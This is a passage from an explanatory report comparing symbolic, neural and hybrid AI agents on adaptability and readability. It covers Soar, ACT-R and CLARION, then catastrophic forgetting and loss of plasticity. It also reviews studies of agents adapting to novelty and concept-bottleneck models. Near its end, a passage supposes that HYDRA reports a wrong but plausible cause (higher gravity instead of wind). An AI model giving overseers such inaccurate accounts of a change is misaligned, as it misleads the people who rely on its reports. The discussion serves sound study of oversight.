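Vernon and colleagues judged cognitivist systems brittle but more capable at the time. They wrote that emergent systems "should in theory be much less brittle", although people could build only very limited examples. The philosopher Andy Clark had objected that the showcase examples of the dynamical approach were tasks that did not require higher-level reasoning. Vernon and colleagues also thought that dynamical emergent systems had to learn in real time through their own bodies and could not be given an advanced skill ready-made. That limit does not apply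 to neural networks in general, because engineers routinely train a network on recorded data and copy its weights into other machines.

Hybrid systems seemed to offer the adaptability of emergent systems with the head start of symbolic ones. The vision researcher Gösta Granlund argued for them because he considered "behavioral plasticity" the key issue. He defined it as an embodied system's ability to learn a task that nobody explicitly designed it for. Vernon and colleagues doubted that such opposed philosophies would combine well, but some of the best-known architectures already combined written rules with learning.

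### Soar, which writes its own rules

John Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed Soar in the early 1980s. A designer supplies the first if-then rules, and Soar adds more by a process called *chunking*.

Suppose a Soar version of the delivery robot has a heavy parcel and a low battery. It reaches two openings, one leading to a ramp and one to a lift. Its rules propose both and rank neither. This is an *impasse*, and Soar responds by creating a *subgoal*, which here is to choose between the openings. Three more rules apply inside the subgoal:

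- If a route climbs a ramp and the parcel is heavy, the route drains the battery.
- If a route drains the battery and the battery is low, the route will fail.
- If a route will fail, prefer any other route on offer.

The *result* is a preference for the lift, which ends the impasse. Soar then traces the result back through the rules that produced it. The preference depended on the predicted failure, which depended on the drain and the low battery, and the drain depended on the ramp and the heavy parcel. Soar concluded the drain and the failure within the subgoal, so the trace passes through them and stops at facts that were in memory before the impasse. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, or *chunk*. If the battery is low, the parcel is heavy, one opening leads to a ramp and another opening is available, Soar will now prefer the other opening. The colour of the doors is not in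 the chunk because no rule tested it. When the same situation recurs, the chunk applies at once and Soar needs no subgoal.

So a symbolic system can change its behaviour through experience and leave a readable record of the change. But in this example it has learned nothing that its rules did not already imply. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich pointed out this limit in 1986, distinguishing programs that become faster from programs that gain knowledge. Soar's developers replied the next year with programs that used chunking to memorise facts from outside the system.

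Chunks can also have side effects. The new chunk does not mention lifts, so it can also affect choices between other routes. Suppose the robot next has to choose between a ramp and a flight of stairs, again with a heavy parcel and a low battery, and that its warning about stairs applies only when it compares routes in a subgoal. Without the chunk, it would find fault with both routes and reach another impasse. The chunk makes it prefer the stairs immediately, so no impasse occurs, no subgoal is created, and the warning never applies.

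The designer could have prevented this by writing the warning as a ban that always applies. But the danger isn't apparent from the wording of the chunk or the warning, and someone who checked the chunk against the trip that produced it would find it correct. Checking is even harder when there are many rules, and by the mid-1990s Robert Doorenbos at Carnegie Mellon University was working with Soar programs that had learned more than 100,000.

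Chunking alone cannot let Soar represent things its sensors don't detect, because it builds conditions only from what symbols in memory already represent. Soar can create a symbol for a new combination, such as a heavy parcel on a low battery, but like version A of the delivery robot, it could not represent a wet floor without a suitable sensor.

A person teaches Rosie, a robot built on Soar, by showing it an object and using a word for the object's colour or shape. A statistical classifier then learns which visual measurements go with the word. Kotseruba and Tsotsos note that this perceptual system belongs to Rosie, since Soar itself has none for physical sensors. The result is something like Harnad's design, a readable word attached to a learned detector, although Rosie's builders chose the measurements.

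### ACT-R, where numbers choose among the rules

John Anderson and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon built ACT-R to model human thinking, including its speed and its mistakes. An ACT-R program has readable if-then rules and facts, with numbers attached to both.

Each rule has a *utility*, which ACT-R updates after a reward:

new utility = old utility + α(reward − old utility)

The learning rate α is often 0.2. Suppose a rule for taking the ramp has a utility of 5 and a rule for taking the lift has 4.5. If a trip up the ramp fails and earns a reward of 0, the ramp rule's utility drops to 5 + 0.2 × (0 − 5) = 4. ACT-R will then usually choose the lift, even though the text of both rules is unchanged. It adds random noise to the utilities, so the robot will sometimes still try the ramp.

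Each fact in ACT-R has an *activation* that depends on how often and how recently the program has used it. In the basic formula, each past use contributes one divided by the square root of the time since then, and the activation is the logarithm of the total. A fact used 4 and 16 seconds ago has a total of 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75. A fact used once, 100 seconds ago, has a total of 0.1, so ACT-R will retrieve it more slowly and may fail to retrieve it at all, even though it would still appear in a printout of the program's memory.

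In ACT-R, the readable rules and facts list what the program could do, and the numbers largely determine which of these things it does. Someone who audited only the rules and facts would therefore miss most of what experience had changed. The problem is much milder than in a large neural network, because each number in ACT-R has one known function and a person can look it up.

### CLARION, which extracts rules from a network

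Ron Sun, a cognitive scientist, designed CLARION in the 1990s to model how people learn a skill before they can explain it. Its lower level is a neural network that learns by trial and error to estimate how well each action will turn out. Its upper level holds explicit rules, which CLARION can derive from the network's behaviour.

After each action, CLARION checks whether the outcome beat the network's estimate by a set margin. If it did, and no existing rule covers the case, CLARION writes one. The "if" part lists all the current inputs, and the "then" part is the action the system has just taken. A rule like this is accurate but very narrow, so CLARION tries to widen it by accepting one more value of one input. It compares versions using their records of success and failure:

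score = (successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2)

The added numbers stop a single success from counting as certainty. CLARION actually compares the logarithms of these scores, which puts them in the same order. Suppose the delivery robot now has a sensor for wet floors, and speeding up worked well on a dry floor one morning. CLARION might later have this record:

| When to speed up | Successes | Failures | Score |
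|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Dry floor, morning | 3 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Dry floor, morning or afternoon | 7 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Dry or wet floor, morning | 3 | 4 | 0.44 |

The original rule does much better than speeding up everywhere, so it is a good candidate for widening. Including afternoons raises the score and including wet floors lowers it, so CLARION widens the rule to cover dry floors in the morning or afternoon. If later failures lower its score, CLARION narrows the rule again or deletes it. Sun and Todd Peterson reported in 1998 that in simulated mazes and minefields, the two levels together learned better than the network alone.

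The extracted rules summarise situations in which the network's actions succeeded, using inputs that a designer named, but they do not translate the network's weights. The network also keeps running, and CLARION uses both levels to select actions. The rules therefore describe only part of the policy, and where no rule applies, the network alone determines the action.

### Eighty-four architectures and no agreed labels

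If the trade-off were a general law, symbolic architectures should be easier to read and emergent ones should adapt better. Kotseruba and Tsotsos sorted 84 cognitive architectures along these lines. From an estimated 300, they selected those that had been implemented, used in practice and described in several peer-reviewed papers, though they relaxed the last two criteria somewhat for recent projects.

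According to Kotseruba and Tsotsos, symbolic systems take a lot of work to fill with knowledge but are fully functional once that is done. They are good at planning and reasoning but worse at perception and coping with a changing environment. Emergent systems adapt and learn, but they need training before they do anything useful and may lose old knowledge as they learn new behaviour. Kotseruba and Tsotsos say these systems are also less transparent, because their knowledge is no longer a set of separate symbols.

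This familiar trade-off comes from the survey's general description of the two groups. The survey did not measure how well people could read or predict any of the 84 systems.

Hybrids are the largest group of cognitive architectures. Interest in purely symbolic designs was strongest from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, and most architectures begun after 2000 are hybrids. By the time surveys were presenting the trade-off as a choice between two approaches, most builders were combining them.

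Researchers disagree on how to classify the most famous cognitive architectures. ACT-R and Soar both combine symbols with other elements, but only ACT-R's developers call theirs a hybrid. Two earlier surveys class both as cognitivist, and a third lists both as hybrid. Kotseruba and Tsotsos use Soar and ACT-R to illustrate symbolic processing, then a page or two later place them among the fully integrated hybrids.

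Researchers also disagree about which components are symbolic. Choosing actions by probability counts as symbolic in some architectures and as "sub-symbolic" in others, including ACT-R. Developers had labelled only 34 of the 84 architectures themselves. Kotseruba and Tsotsos therefore applied one rule to all of them, counting explicit symbols and their manipulation as symbolic and everything else, including numbers and probabilities, as sub-symbolic. The rule is consistent, but it would make MYCIN a hybrid because of its certainty factors, which people wrote by hand and which did not change with experience. Knowing that a system is a hybrid in this sense therefore helps very little in judging whether it adapts or whether people can read it.

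The parts are more informative when examined separately. Brooks's modules are readable and fixed. Soar's chunks are readable and come from experience, as do ACT-R's utilities. CLARION's network is hard to read and keeps changing. Like the delivery robot example, these working systems support the view that readability and plasticity are not mutually exclusive in general.

A narrower version of the claim still holds. When these systems needed to draw new distinctions from raw sensor data, they relied on a hard-to-read learned component, like Rosie's classifier. The readable kinds of learning in Soar, ACT-R and CLARION all rearranged or reweighted features that someone had already supplied. Critics who found symbols brittle had objected to those supplied features.

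### Adding a language model

Language models are a new source of knowledge for these architectures. Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao and colleagues proposed in 2023 that programs built around language models should organise their memory as Soar does, with separate stores for current information, facts, past events and skills. Sun has argued for using a language model as the intuitive lower level of an architecture like CLARION, with explicit rules above it.

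James Kirk, Robert Wray, Peter Lindes and Laird tested a combination of this kind with a Soar robot that learned household tasks in simulation. When the robot had not learned what to do with an object, it prompted a language model for several possible goals. It checked whether each suggestion used words in its vocabulary, mentioned objects it could see and described actions it could carry out. If a suggestion failed a check, the robot sent the language model a description of the problem and requested a repaired version. The language model then helped to choose among the suggestions that passed. The robot completed 77 to 94 per cent of its tasks without human help, and all of them when a person could approve or reject the proposed goals.

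This eases the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, because the person only has to answer yes or no to a goal stated in plain English. But the robot's own checks cover only what its symbols can express. It can reject a suggestion to put a mug in a dishwasher that isn't there, but if the dishwasher is there and the owner wants this mug washed by hand, the suggestion passes every check and only the owner can correct it.

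## How learned and symbolic systems cope with change, 1989 to 2026

In 2007, Vernon and colleagues expected emergent systems to cope with change better than symbolic ones, but their evidence was mostly theoretical. In later experiments, however, networks that kept learning ran into two problems, and when researchers changed the environment for both kinds of agent, those with a readable model often recovered faster. How much faster depended heavily on what knowledge their designers had built in.

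### Catastrophic forgetting

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a neural network to add. As French recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, the network first learned 17 "ones" sums thoroughly, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. They then trained it on the "twos", such as 2 + 5, without showing it the ones again. Within a few rounds it got most of the ones wrong, and soon it could not answer any of them correctly. This abrupt loss of old knowledge during new learning is called *catastrophic forgetting*.

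The two sets of sums don't contradict each other, so the fault lies in how the network learns. The usual training method, *backpropagation*, compares the network's output with the right answer, works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. It uses only the errors on the current training examples. While the network is being trained on the twos, answering 7 to 4 + 1 doesn't add to the error, and nothing preserves the weights that used to produce 5. In a distributed representation, most of those weights are used for both sets. The delivery robot had the same problem when training on red doors made it take the stairs, though it had only one shared number.

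French contrasts the network with people, who forget less abruptly. In an older experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal", for instance), then gradually forgot those pairs as they learned new adjectives for the same syllables.

Some researchers tried to reduce the overlap between a network's representations, which limits forgetting but also reduces generalisation somewhat. A simpler remedy is *replay*, which mixes old examples into the new training data. It works well if someone has kept the old examples and knows which old skills matter.

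### Loss of plasticity

A network can also become worse at learning new things, whether or not it remembers the old ones. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Dohare, Hernandez Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained a network on a long sequence of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. They scored it on the task it had just practised, so forgetting earlier tasks could not lower the score.

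According to a 2023 version of the paper, the deep network's accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the network was still learning, but it did about as well as a linear network, which can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. By then, the deep network's extra layers gave it almost no advantage.

One suspected cause is units that stop responding to their inputs. Many networks use units that output their total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a unit has two inputs between 0 and 1, weights of 0.4 and 0.3, and a bias that training has lowered to −2. Its total can never exceed −1.3, so it outputs zero for every input. Changing any of its weights slightly still gives zero, so backpropagation leaves the unit unchanged. Dohare and colleagues also found that weights grew larger over time, which reduces the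 effect of each adjustment, and that units became more alike, which leaves fewer distinct features to build on. These changes accompany the decline, but how they produce it is less clear. *The Dual Nature of Plasticity Loss in Deep Continual Learning* distinguishes two contrasting types of loss and describes the underlying mechanisms as insufficiently understood.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, scores each unit by how active it is and how strongly it feeds into later units. It periodically gives a very small fraction of the lowest-scoring units new random incoming weights. It also sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement hardly affects the network's current behaviour. In their experiments, this kept the network able to learn for as long as they ran it. Pulling all weights gently towards zero also helped a good deal, especially when combined with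 small random changes to them.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that networks don't have to lose plasticity, but that preventing the loss requires some randomness as well as small error-reducing steps. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) found that several methods for preventing it that had worked in other settings failed for agents that learn by trial and error from their own recent experience.

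### What large pretrained models changed

Forgetting is a smaller problem in the large models of 2026. Chan gives several reasons in the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*. Large models have more capacity, so new learning interferes less with old. Engineers can leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added ones, and can replay data from earlier training. Often they don't change any weights, and instead put new information in the prompt or let the model look it up in a database or in its own notes.

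Chan calls these solutions incomplete because most of them handle a single step of adaptation and do not build on one another. Forgetting also remains a problem. Chan cites a finding that further training on harmless, commonly used data can weaken a model's safety training. A company that trains a model on its product catalogue would probably test the model on the catalogue but might not think to retest which requests it refuses.

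Chan also lists loss of plasticity as a challenge, but the remedies in the talk address forgetting. In practice, developers mostly avoid the problem. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, observe that deep learning has specialised in "train-once" settings, where a network learns from one large data set and then stops learning. A frozen model's weights do not change during use, so it cannot lose its ability to learn. If its circumstances change, it depends on new text in its input or on its developer's next version, much as XCON depended on DEC's maintainers.

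### Agents that repair their own model

In 2019 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched SAIL-ON, a research programme on agents that face novel situations after release. Much of the resulting work uses a *planner*, a program that takes a written description of each action's conditions and effects and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. If a description is out of date, the plan fails. The researchers wanted the agent to find out what had changed and correct the description itself.

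*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes HYDRA, an agent whose world model covers its actions and things that happen by themselves, such as a ball falling under gravity. HYDRA predicts the outcome of its plan and compares this with what it observes. If the gap exceeds a threshold, it searches for a repair to the model. At each step, it raises or lowers one quantity in the model by a fixed amount, simulates the episode again and measures the new gap. It favours repairs that close the gap with few changes.

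In one test, HYDRA had to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart. After seven episodes, Mohan and colleagues made the cart ten times heavier. HYDRA's model gave the cart a mass of 1 and allowed changes in steps of 1. One repair it found only added 9 to the mass, reducing the gap to 0.0068, below the threshold of 0.009. HYDRA returned to nearly full performance in as few as six episodes. Mohan and colleagues compared it with a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard system for *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The DQN's score fell to about 20 per cent of the maximum with the heavier cart, and had recovered to only about 40 per cent after 300 more episodes.

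HYDRA's repair is also easy for an overseer to check because it amounts to a statement that the cart is nine units heavier, while the DQN's new weights provide no comparable statement.

But HYDRA started with a large advantage. Its designers had written the physics of carts and poles into its model, along with a list of quantities it could change, including the mass of the cart. They also selected changes they expected the method to handle. The DQN had to learn everything from practice. The result shows how useful an otherwise correct model with one wrong number is, but it is much weaker evidence of how the two systems would compare if neither had built-in physics.

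*RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) deals with changes that adjusting a number cannot fix. Its agent uses a planner and a written description of the objects and actions to make a pogo stick in a grid world modelled on Minecraft. When a step of the plan fails, the agent starts a reinforcement learner for that step alone. The learner earns a reward for reaching any situation from which the planner can finish the job.

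In one test, the agent suddenly needed an axe to break trees. RAPid-Learn's main version adapted in about 2,350 steps, while two networks that had already learned the whole task and kept training after the change needed about 98,000 and 557,000. In a harder test, rubber came only from a new kind of tree, and the agent had to stand one block away from it and place a tap beside it. RAPid-Learn adapted in about 28,500 steps, and neither network converged on a solution.

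RAPid-Learn's designers supplied the agent's description of the original world. The altered environment identified the new objects and actions for the agent, which deliberately tried new actions more often. But the description had no term for standing one block away from a tree, and Goel and colleagues say the agent could not have overcome any of their changes by exploring with the known terms alone. It had to learn the missing skill in a network. Someone reading its plan would see that the agent now has another way to get rubber, but not what that way is. Goel and colleagues were working on turning such skills into symbolic actions, which they describe as non-trivial.

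In *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an agent called WorldCloner learns its own rules. Each rule gives conditions, an action and an effect. For example, if the agent is holding the yellow key and unlocks the door, the door opens. WorldCloner widens a rule's conditions when it sees the same effect outside those conditions, and splits the rule when the effect doesn't occur as expected. The designers still chose which features the rules could use, including the type, colour and position of objects, what the agent is carrying, and whether a door is locked.

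WorldCloner can correct a rule after one observation, but the neural policy that chooses its actions needs much more practice, so it uses the corrected rules to simulate some of that practice. When Balloch and colleagues made a blue key open the door instead of the yellow one, WorldCloner needed about 980,000 steps in the real environment to recover. A similar policy without a world model, trained with a common method, PPO, needed 2.25 million. DreamerV2, whose world model is a neural network, needed 530,000 but made more than 200 times as many policy updates as WorldCloner.

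So WorldCloner's rules could be correct long before its behaviour adapted to the change. An overseer might read in the rules that the yellow key no longer opens the door, then watch the agent fetch that key anyway.

| Change | Agent with a symbolic model | Learning-only agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cart becomes ten times heavier | HYDRA: nearly full performance in as few as 6 episodes | DQN: about 40% after 300 episodes |
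| Trees need an axe | RAPid-Learn: 2,350 steps | 98,000 and 557,000 steps |
| Rubber comes only from a new tree | RAPid-Learn: 28,500 steps | Neither settled on a solution |
| A different key opens the door | WorldCloner: 980,000 steps | PPO: 2.25 million; DreamerV2: 530,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes safe | WorldCloner: 83,000 steps | PPO: 139,000; DreamerV2 never adapted |
| Safe lava becomes deadly | WorldCloner: 1.07 million steps | PPO: 2.08 million; DreamerV2: 1.05 million |

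The agents had trouble learning that the lava had become safe because they had no reason to touch it. The old route to the goal still worked, so DreamerV2 kept using it and never discovered the shortcut across the lava. The other two agents took more than 25,000 steps to react. A human-readable rule that lava kills will also stay wrong until something tests it.

### Easier Atari games

The agents in these experiments could keep learning after the change. Most released systems are frozen, so it also matters how well a trained policy copes with change without further training. *HackAtari*, a tool released in 2024, makes this easy to test by altering Atari games while they run. It overwrites parts of the console's memory, which can change an object's colour, stop an enemy from moving or remove the enemy.

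*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) used the tool mainly to make games easier. In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and in one altered version all the cars stand still. An altered version of Kangaroo removes the deadly monkeys and coconuts. If an agent does worse on such a game, added difficulty can't be the reason.

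Blüml and colleagues tested several kinds of neural network agent on about 30 variations of 17 games. Each agent had been trained on 200 million frames of the original game, and every kind did much worse overall on the variations. The strongest, IMPALA, still averaged above the human level on the variations, but it lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 that people also played.

About 130 people each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for another 15 minutes and its altered version for 15 more. Their scores were higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games, slightly lower in one and clearly lower only in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. They had not trained on 200 million frames, but they brought everyday knowledge to the games, such as what a parked car is.

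Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of objects, with properties such as position, colour and size, instead of the raw picture. One design, SCoBots, uses a *decision tree* as its policy, a branching series of readable tests that ends in an action. Its performance fell by about 20 per cent overall, the smallest drop of any agent. Changing colours barely affected the object-based agents, but changing how a game worked still caused large drops in most cases, even though the agents had a symbol for every object involved.

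The object list identifies what is on the screen, but the agent still has to learn which objects to use and how. In Pong, a symbolic agent learned to follow its opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Such a policy can work perfectly until the opponent stops moving. Blüml and colleagues take their results as evidence that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts of this kind. That is a reasonable interpretation when removing a misleading cue ruins an agent's play, but a network may also fail because the new picture is unlike anything in its training.

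*HackAtari* (2024) showed that these networks could master the altered games when trained on them from the start. For example, they could learn to cross a road of parked cars, even though training on a busy road did not prepare them for it.

### The Towers of Hanoi

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compares a hybrid system with a *vision-language-action model* (VLA) on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A simulated robot arm must move a tower of blocks from one place to another, one block at a time, using a third place as a spare and never putting a larger block on a smaller one. The VLA is a large network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs the robot's movements.

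The VLA was π0, an open model already trained extensively on robot data. Duggan and colleagues trained it further on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete three-block games and the rest starting partway through. One version received only the instruction "Play Towers of Hanoi". Another received a correct plan, one step at a time, in sentences such as "Pick the red block."

The hybrid was trained on 50 demonstrations of moving a single block, with no complete games. People had labelled the changes of state in these demonstrations, and a logic program found symbols and action rules that accounted for the labelled changes, including the rule about block sizes. At test time, a planner used these rules to find the moves, a vision network located the blocks, and small networks carried out each movement.

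| | Hybrid | VLA, single instruction | VLA, correct plan supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block moved | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three-block puzzle solved | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four-block puzzle solved | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Training time | 34 minutes | over 40 hours | nearly 40 hours |
| Training energy (megajoules) | 0.85 | 68.5 | 64.9 |

Training the VLA took roughly 80 times as much energy as training the hybrid. When running, the VLA used about 8 kilojoules for each attempt at the three-block puzzle, compared with 0.8 for the hybrid.

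The VLA's 34 per cent success rate may mostly reflect clumsiness rather than a failure to reason. The three-block puzzle takes seven moves. If the VLA completes each move 87 per cent of the time, and one failure ends the attempt, it should solve the puzzle about 0.87⁷ = 38 per cent of the time even with perfect knowledge of the rules. This estimate is rough, because the failures were bunched early in the game. But it fits the errors Duggan and colleagues saw, which were mostly missed grasps and inaccurate placement, with the moves usually in the right order.

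The four-block puzzle takes 15 moves, and the same calculation gives 12 per cent. The VLA never solved it, and this time it did get the sequence wrong. The first move must take the top block to the spare platform, rather than to the final platform as in the three-block puzzle. Both versions of the VLA tried to follow the three-block route, including the one told to use the spare platform.

Both systems had trained on all four blocks, and the moves and the size rule had not changed. Only the sequence was new, and a planner can work out a new sequence from old rules. The test therefore suited the hybrid unusually well. The hybrid did not have to recognise an unfamiliar object or discover a rule missing from its demonstrations, and π0's broad pretraining was of little use.

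The result doesn't set a limit for VLAs in general either. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise a different VLA's success rate from 17.3 to 97.6 per cent on the long tasks in LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot tests. A VLA can therefore become reliable at a long task with enough practice, but it is still unclear whether it could solve a longer version that it hadn't practised.

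Other groups still combine the two approaches. *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (Chavan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) still describes VLAs as brittle in long procedures, and adds an explicit chart of which steps depend on which. In *NS-VLA* (2026), a learned policy that follows a written sequence of steps succeeded in 60 per cent of trials on a real robot arm, against 40 per cent for a VLA without such a sequence. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision-language model picks out the facts that matter for a household task and a planner works out the actions, with success rates above 90 per cent in two simulators. All three systems use a network for perception and keep the order of the steps in a form people can read.

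### Changes that fit the vocabulary and changes that don't

These experiments suggest that a symbolic model updates quickly when its existing terms can describe the change. A heavier cart is a new value for a quantity that HYDRA already had, and a four-block tower is a new arrangement of familiar blocks. If the change requires a new concept, or noticing something the sensors or detectors do not pick out, the agent has to learn, usually in a network. Thierauf and Scheutz's *Robots that Learn to Solve Symbolic Novelties with Self-Generated RL Simulations* proposes using such learning to expand the fixed set of facts that a symbolic system works with.

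Mohan and colleagues' work on HYDRA comes closest to a direct test, because they tried many changes on agents with the same general design. HYDRA adapted to changes in mass, pushing force and gravity, all of which were on its lists of adjustable quantities. It also adapted within one episode when trees began to yield more logs. The number of logs per tree was on the lists too, so this change fell within HYDRA's vocabulary, even though Mohan and colleagues class it as a new kind of interaction.

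HYDRA did much worse on changes outside the lists. In its version of the game Angry Birds, it noticed most new types of object, but Mohan and colleagues do not report that it learned how any of them behaved. It mistook a new orange bird for a red one. Its monitor for unexpected scores could barely detect a storm that blew birds off course. The monitor's ability to tell stormy levels from ordinary ones was 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.91 when gravity stopped affecting the birds.

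Other results show that having the right terms is not enough. SCoBots could represent where every car was, but nothing revised its decision tree when the cars stopped. WorldCloner corrected its rule about the keys almost at once, but DreamerV2 changed its behaviour before WorldCloner did. WorldCloner's policy has to be retrained, whereas HYDRA's planner uses a repaired model in its next plan, so the speed of adaptation depends partly on how the agent uses its model. Some changes also make adaptation impossible. When Mohan and colleagues raised gravity to about eight times its normal strength, the pole could no longer be balanced, and HYDRA kept proposing repairs that could not help.

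There is less evidence that networks cope better with change. If they are better at forming new concepts, they should do best when the existing symbols can't describe a change, but the learning-only agents did worst in RAPid-Learn's test with the new rubber tree. They had to relearn a long task from rewards, while RAPid-Learn's network had to learn only one step because a planner brought the agent to that point. People building hybrid systems also designed most of these experiments and chose the changes. A fairer test would include changes chosen by someone else, some of them visible only in raw images.

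A system like HYDRA may also mislead an overseer by producing a readable but wrong explanation when a change falls outside its vocabulary. Suppose a steady headwind makes the birds fall short in Angry Birds. HYDRA's model includes gravity but not wind, and a higher value for gravity would also make the birds fall short. The search could settle on that value and bring the gap below the threshold, and HYDRA would then report that gravity had increased. The agent might hit its targets again, but someone who trusted the report would be unprepared if the wind changed direction.

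## Concept layers and policies turned into programs, 2018 to 2026

HYDRA's designers wrote its readable model by hand before the agent learned anything. Other researchers start with a learning system and try to get something readable from it, either by building named concepts into a network or by fitting a program to a trained one. Whether this is worth doing depends partly on an older dispute about whether a readable model has to be less accurate.

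### Does readability cost accuracy?

In May 2017 DARPA, the agency behind SAIL-ON, launched a programme on explainable AI. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe an apparent tension between how well a learning method performs and how well people can understand what it has learned. They illustrate it with a graph they call "notional", which was drawn without measuring explainability. The graph puts neural networks at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the explainable but inaccurate end, with other methods in between. A DARPA slide also labels the explainability axis "notional".

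Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict. Her claim is strongest for structured data, meaning tables with interpretable columns, such as a person's age or number of past arrests. She writes that simple models often do about as well as deep networks on such data.

Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest just as accurately. Using fewer inputs also leaves less room for clerical error. If people mistype 1 per cent of the entries, the chance of filling in all 130 correctly is 0.99¹³⁰, or about 27 per cent.

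Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent. Because the team could read the models, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was produced. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, a benefit that a comparison on a fixed data set does not measure.

Simple models can do well because many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The *Rashomon set* contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) shows that, under certain assumptions, a large Rashomon set includes simpler models. The rough argument is that if good models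 fill a large region of the space of possible models, and every point in that space is close to a simple model, then that region contains some simple models.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) traces the effect to noise. Suppose 60 out of 100 people with identical records are rearrested, for reasons not in the data. No model can predict more than 60 of the outcomes correctly, and a short rule reaches that limit as easily as a deep network. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests training several very different kinds of algorithm on the same data as a practical test. If they score about the same, a simple and accurate model is more likely to exist.

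This doesn't guarantee a simple model for every task. An expert can usually name the bird in a clear photograph, so there is little noise of this kind, and no short formula over pixel values is likely to match the expert. Even if one did, a birdwatcher couldn't make sense of it. A photograph first has to be turned into meaningful columns like the ones Rudin's tables already had.

### Naming the middle of a network

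A *concept layer* is a network layer whose units are trained to represent concepts that people have named. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, put one in the middle of a network and passed only its output to the later layers. In one of their systems, the first part of the network turns a knee X-ray into ten numbers for features radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. The second part grades the severity of arthritis from those numbers alone. People have to label the concepts in the training images, but not in new ones.

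Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- **Independent:** the first part learns to predict the concepts, and the second learns from the true concept values that people recorded.
- **Sequential:** the first part learns as before, and the second then learns from its predictions, mistakes included.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together, minimising the error in the final answer plus λ times the error in the concepts.

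The designer chooses λ. A large value keeps the units close to the concepts they are named after, while zero gives an ordinary network whose middle units can represent anything.

They tested all three on 36,369 knee X-rays and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The bird network had 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape.

| Training | Error in arthritis grade (root mean square, scale of 0 to 3) | Bird species wrong |
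|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

For the knees, the concept layer did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential version needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. For the birds, the layer raised the error rate by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. One likely reason for the difference is that radiologists already use the ten knee concepts to assign the grade, so the concept layer had a nearly complete vocabulary for the task.

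### Correcting a concept at run time

If a radiologist sees that the bone-spur unit has responded to a flaw in the image, she can overwrite its value and have the second part recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When they corrected all ten, the independently trained model did best, because its second part had learned from true values.

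Correcting the predicted concepts didn't always help. In a joint model with λ set to 0.01, replacing them with the true ones slightly increased the error, because the second part had learned to use numbers that no longer matched their labels. High scores on both concepts and final answers didn't reliably predict how well corrections would work either. Koh and colleagues found that simplifying the second part to a weighted sum made corrections less effective while those scores stayed similar, but they could not explain why.

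The corrections came from recorded labels rather than from radiologists at work, and the simulated experts in the bird task made no mistakes. Each correction also fixes only one case, so the unit will respond to the same flaw in the next X-ray unless someone retrains it.

Concept layers also reduced errors when image backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63 per cent of the birds, compared with 48 to 50 per cent for the concept models. Features such as black wings occur in many species, so the training images showed them against many backgrounds, which may have made them easier to recognise on a new one. Koh and colleagues warn that the benefit might not extend to other concepts or other changes.

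### What a unit's name leaves out

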